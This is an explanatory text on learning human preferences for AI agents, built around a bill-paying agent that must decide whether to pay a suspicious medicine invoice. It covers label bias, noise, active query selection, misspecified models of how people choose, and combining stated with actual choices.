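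Suppose option A is to pay a suspicious invoice for medicine straight away, and option B is to hold it and ask. A respondent picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d + b)))

Here d is the true difference in utility between paying and asking, which we can take to be the difference people would perceive after living with the agent. The new term, b, is the bias in how they perceive that difference when they only imagine the situation. As before, β measures how closely choices follow perceived utilities, but it can now vary between situations and is probably lower in unfamiliar ones.

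Random error increases the number of labels needed to detect a preference, but enough labels can overcome it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose d is −0.5, so people who have lived with the agent prefer that it ask. If b is 0 and β is 1, 37.8% of labels favour paying. With n labels, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.5/√n, and researchers commonly treat a deviation as real once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The expected deviation from an even split reaches that size at about 64 labels. If β is only 0.2, 47.5% of labels favour paying, and reaching that threshold takes about 1,540 labels. Even then, the designers have only about an even chance of detecting the preference, and would need roughly twice as many labels for an 80% chance.

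Now let β be 1 and b be +0.8. Newcomers might lean towards paying because they think about how rare fraud is, but they could just as easily lean the other way. The sum d + b is 0.3, so 57.4% of labels favour paying. From 1,000 labels, the designers would estimate a utility difference of about +0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.43. Any value in that interval would lead the agent to pay. With 10,000 labels, the interval narrows to between 0.26 and 0.34, so the designers become more confident in the wrong answer.

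Two hundred labels from people who have used the agent for a year would give an estimate of about −0.5, with an interval from −0.79 to −0.21. The designers could then subtract one estimate from the other to find that b is about 0.8, give or take 0.3. Even seven experienced people would be a better guide than 1,000 newcomers. About 75% of the time, a majority of the seven would favour asking, while a majority of the newcomers almost never would.

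Random error can also mislead a system that assumes β is the same everywhere. Suppose people prefer, by 0.5 units, that the agent ask, both in a familiar case where β is 1 and in an unfamiliar one where β is 0.2. A reward model that sets β to 1 throughout will estimate the preference at 0.5 units in the familiar case but only 0.1 in the unfamiliar one. It correctly learns that people prefer asking in both, but in the unfamiliar case the agent would give up asking for a gain of 0.2 elsewhere, even though asking is worth 0.5.

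Opposite biases can largely cancel in a reward model trained on everyone's labels. If b is +0.8 for half the newcomers and −0.8 for the other half, 39.4% of labels favour paying and the estimate is −0.43, close to the true value. But an agent that served one family and learned only from its labels would learn that family's full bias.

### Choosing the most informative questions

Labels are expensive, so some systems choose the questions whose answers they expect to be most informative. This is active query selection. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced a criterion that many of these systems use. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, apply it to robots. The robot picks the question with the largest

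information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

Each w is a set of preferences the person might have. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences.

Suppose the bill-paying agent assigns equal probability to d being +1 or −1 for the suspicious invoice. With β at 1, the person would say "pay" 73% of the time if d is +1 and 27% of the time if d is −1, and the information gain is 0.16 bits. In an easier case, the agent assigns equal probability to −3 and −5, and both values mean that she wants it to hold the invoice. She would almost certainly say "hold" either way, so the gain is only 0.013 bits.

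But these figures are correct only if β is 1 for both questions. If the hard case is also unfamiliar and β is really 0.2, its answer provides only 0.007 bits, about half as much as the easy question. An agent that still assumed β was 1 would also learn too much from the answer. After one "pay", it would raise the probability that d is +1 from 50% to 73%, instead of to 55%.

Bıyık and colleagues wanted robots to ask questions that people can answer, so they compared two ways of choosing questions, information gain and an older method called volume removal. A robot using volume removal might ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Volume removal even gives its top score to a choice between two identical movements, which information gain scores at zero. The researchers tested both methods with 15 people in simulations and 12 using a real robot, and participants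 found the information-gain questions easier to answer.

The criterion still tends to select close calls as the system learns. Once the agent has learned that its owner cares more about medicine than magazines, the remaining possibilities differ mainly on cases where the considerations nearly balance. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look for such cases deliberately. Their method calculates a range of plausible values for each utility difference and concentrates on pairs whose range includes zero, where it is still unclear which option people prefer. Zhao and Jun assume that people answer as the formula predicts, and the method saves labels if they do.

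A small bias also does the most damage on close calls. If b is +0.8, the majority will be wrong whenever d is between −0.8 and 0. That is 10% of questions when d is spread evenly from −4 to 4, but 40% when the system asks only questions with d spread evenly from −1 to 1. Once 1,000 biased labels have produced an interval from 0.17 to 0.43, a method that selects questions whose intervals contain zero will stop asking about that question.

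### Simulated people who change their minds

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulations to test what happens when people don't answer as these methods assume. They designed the simulations using evidence of wavering answers from the kidney study, which some of the same researchers had run. Each simulated person answered 5 to 50 questions, each comparing two options with 3 to 15 features. The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active selection, one that used information gain and one that chose the pair closest to the point where its prediction would change. They measured how well each method predicted the person's answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

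In one set of simulations, people changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some began to use only their most important feature, for example, while others switched to entirely new preferences. With five features, the information-gain method often recovered and overtook random questions within 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions using answers that no longer applied.

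The kind of random error also mattered. When people weighed the features consistently but made mistakes in their final choice, choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random, even with a lot of noise. But neither active method had an advantage over random questions, at almost every noise level, when the weights themselves varied from answer to answer. This second kind of error seems closer to a constructed preference, in which the weight of each fact can change with the question.

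The active methods also lost much of their advantage when the system had the wrong kind of model, such as one without a feature people cared about. A bill-paying agent would have this problem if its model left out how many tablets remain.

Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones. This could help if people settle on a stable preference as they practise, but the designers would need to know roughly when that happens. Neither approach would remove a bias that persists. The experiments show that active selection can fail, but because all the people in them were simulated, they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

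### When the model of the respondent is wrong

A reward model that leaves out b uses a wrong model of how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much this matters when a system infers rewards from people's actions. They first proved that even if a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, the inferred rewards can be almost as wrong as possible. But to construct such a person, they had to change her behaviour at precisely the actions the system happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

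Their second result is more encouraging. Under a condition that rules out such abrupt changes, the average squared error in the rewards is at most

(2/c) × D

where D measures how far people's real behaviour differs from the model's predictions, and c is larger when behaviour responds more strongly to rewards. Better models of people therefore tighten the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in a moon-landing game, for which 10 people provided demonstrations. Players often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and the system inferred their goal more accurately as its model of their behaviour improved.

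The bound limits the size of the error but doesn't guarantee that the agent makes the right choice. In the bill-paying example, the squared error is 0.8², or 0.64, which is below the bound of about 0.85 for utility differences in the relevant range. The theorem holds, but the agent still pays when it should ask, because the two options are close enough in utility that an error within the bound can reverse the choice.

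When a system infers people's preferences, failing to account for a bias can do more harm than the bias itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which a system could still infer people's rewards fairly well if it had a correct model of the kind of mistakes they made. Its inferences became much worse when it assumed that people made only random mistakes. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. A system that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers the smaller one.

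A similar error occurs when the system is wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) notes that, in the most extreme case, the system can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a respondent wants the agent to phone the supplier, but the form offers only "pay" and "hold", so she picks "hold". If the system treats the phone call as one of her options, it will wrongly infer that she prefers holding to phoning.

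The assumed formula can matter even with unlimited labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two formulas, one based on the rewards in a clip and the other on the quality of the agent's decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later trained people to follow these formulas. If one clip shows a car about to crash into a wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, the first clip scores higher under the reward-based formula, because only the scraped car has already lost points.

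Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels generated by the second formula are enough to recover rewards that lead to the right behaviour, while labels generated by the first may not be. The second formula also predicted real people's choices better. But the proof applies only if people judge clips as the second formula describes, which requires them to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less able to do this where they have less expertise.

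### Can a richer model find the bias?

Including b in the model doesn't let the system estimate it from newcomers' labels, because those labels identify only the sum d + b. A true difference of −0.5 with a bias of 0.8 produces 57.4% support for paying, as does a true difference of 0.3 with no bias or a true difference of 1 with a bias of −0.7. More labels make the estimate of the sum more precise, but neither more labels nor a more elaborate model of random error can separate d from b.

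Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They imagined an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to separate what the person wants from how she turns her wants into actions, including her mistakes. Any set of wants fits, because each one, combined with some pattern of mistakes, would produce the same behaviour.

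Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour. One very simple explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. Another is that she wants nothing and acts for no reason. And for any sensible account of her wants and mistakes, there is an equally simple one in which she wants the opposite and reliably chooses what she likes least. The observer therefore needs some assumption about her wants or mistakes that doesn't come from her behaviour.

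People make such assumptions all the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a system that infers what someone wanted from their choices, allowing for false beliefs and temptation. Its conclusions resembled those of people who saw the same choices, which is a good reason to build known human weaknesses into a model. But this approach works because researchers and other people already agree that, for example, someone who gives in to temptation may not want what she chose. People agree much less about what counts as a mistake in a situation nobody has faced.

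Treating experienced people's answers as unbiased is also an assumption. Recent luck with invoices can sway them, and owners who disliked the agent may have stopped using it, so their answers would be missing. The assumption is more reasonable for experienced people than for newcomers, but we can't verify it from the labels.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show how to use an outside standard once designers have one. They study language models that label chatbot replies in place of people. Their formula adds a bias term to Bradley-Terry, and they estimate it together with people's preferences from a mix of AI and human labels. For one preference and one bias, the useful information in the AI labels is

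A − C²/D

In this formula, A measures how much the labels depend on the preference, D how much they depend on the bias, and C how far the two effects overlap. For the suspicious invoice, raising d changes newcomers' answers in exactly the same way as raising b, so A, C and D are equal and the useful information is zero. Newcomers' labels can then help estimate d only if the designers assume something about b.

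Newcomers' labels become useful when designers know the bias b from another case. Suppose newcomers' answers about a suspicious electricity bill give an estimate of +0.5. Subtracting the bias of 0.8 found for medicine gives −0.3, so the agent should ask. But the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to +0.04 even with 1,000 new labels, mostly because the designers measured b with only 200 experienced people. The correction is also valid only if people misjudge both cases by the same amount, which nobody has checked.

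Du and colleagues also explain how active selection can make a seemingly harmless bias matter. Suppose an AI labeller favours the first reply 10 percentage points too often in half of the cases and 10 points too rarely in the other half. The errors cancel out across all the cases, but if the system picks 80% of its questions from the first half, the average error is 6 points in favour of the first reply.

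They tested their method on nearly 50,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, with 17 different AI labellers. Choosing questions with the bias in mind reduced a measure of the harm from wrong preferences by 29.1%, compared with a similar method that ignored the bias at that step. Accuracy in predicting human choices rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%. Their theory and simulations show that the method can do worse if it has learned the form of the bias from too little data. In this experiment, it learned that form from 8,575 comparisons with both human and AI labels. For an unfamiliar situation, the equivalent would be thousands of answers from people who had lived through it.

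### Confidence, abstention and repetition

Designers can ask respondents how sure they are and give more weight to confident answers. Suppose 500 newcomers are confident (β = 1), 500 are unsure (β = 0.2), and both groups have a bias of 0.8. Overall, 54.5% of labels favour paying. Dropping the unsure answers raises this to 57.4%, which makes the labels less noisy but more misleading. Confidence weighting would help if confident people were also less biased. Certainty questions reduced exaggeration in studies of prices, but those researchers could use real payments to check which certainty cutoff worked.

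A "cannot say" option lets people without an opinion avoid guessing. Bıyık and colleagues tested a related option, "About Equal", and found that it reduced wrong answers in simulations. Under their formula and settings, 33% of biased newcomers would choose "pay", 21% "hold" and 45% "About Equal". Of those choosing a side, 61% would choose "pay", so the option doesn't remove the bias.

Designers should record "about equal" and "cannot say" as separate answers, because only "about equal" shows that the utilities are close. They could use a high rate of "cannot say" to identify situations that people need to experience before judging.

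When 75% of people favor holding an invoice, designers can repeat the question to learn whether everyone shares the same weak preference or half firmly prefer holding it and half answer at random. If everyone shares the weak preference, 62.5% of people would give the same answer twice, compared with 75% if half answer at random. Repeating the question helps designers find non-attitudes and estimate β, but it doesn't let them estimate b, because a biased person can repeat her mistake.

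### Combining stated and actual choices

Transport economists often need to predict how people will use something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new railway. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating preferences from people's real journeys and survey answers together. In their model, people give cost and travel time the same relative weight in both. A scale parameter, μ (mu), allows the survey answers to have more or less random error than the journeys, much as a separate β would.

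Suppose families' real decisions about invoices give a weight of 2 to a high risk of fraud and 1 to a late delivery, while their hypothetical answers give weights of 1 and 0.5. Both hypothetical weights are half the real ones, so μ is 0.5 and the hypothetical answers differ only in being noisier. If a new feature, such as having the agent phone the supplier, has a weight of 0.4 in the hypothetical answers, the designers can double it to 0.8 to compare it with the weights from real decisions.

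A model can also include terms that apply only to survey answers, as *Influence of High-Speed Railway System on Inter-city Travel Behavior in Vietnam* (2018) does alongside a scale parameter. These terms can capture a bias in answers about options that people have also used. For example, if surveys exaggerate the appeal of trains that already run, comparing the answers with real journeys will show it.

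The method is weakest for the new option. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) combines actual and stated choices, but e-scooters and shared electric bikes appear only in some of the imagined scenarios. If respondents were too enthusiastic about scooters in general, the data on real journeys couldn't correct that bias. The researchers also tested their models on real journeys, which couldn't reveal it either. Likewise, if families overrate the idea of an agent that phones suppliers, doubling the weight also doubles the error.

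### Acting before the answer is known

An agent can also wait and ask its owner when a real invoice arrives. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, designed a robot that asks only when it expects the answer to improve its next decisions by more than a set threshold. In a driving simulation, it asked fewer questions and performed better than two simpler methods.

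Suppose the bill-paying agent is 60% sure that its owner would want a payment to go through. Paying is worth 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't, and not paying is worth 0. If the agent simply pays, the expected value is 0.2. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the expected value is 0.6, so asking adds 0.4. If the agent is 95% sure, asking adds only 0.05. If interrupting her subtracts 0.1, the agent would ask in the first case and pay without asking in the second.

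Biased labels can therefore disable this safeguard by making the agent overconfident. To prevent this, designers can account for their uncertainty about b. If they think b is probably between −0.8 and +0.8 and treat 0.8 as its standard deviation, the interval for d after 1,000 newcomers' labels runs from about −1.3 to +1.9. More labels from newcomers hardly narrow it. The designers could base the 0.8 on earlier cases in which both newcomers and experienced people answered.

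Caution can also do harm, since a held invoice can leave someone without medicine. Myers and colleagues assume that people answer with a fixed β, but Yan's participants approved many actions that they had earlier ruled out. If an agent always asks, its owner never finds out what it is like when it pays without asking. With the owner's permission, designers could let the agent pay randomly chosen small suspicious invoices and promise to refund any fraud. But the refund would remove most of the financial harm, so her judgment might not apply to larger invoices that she has to cover herself.
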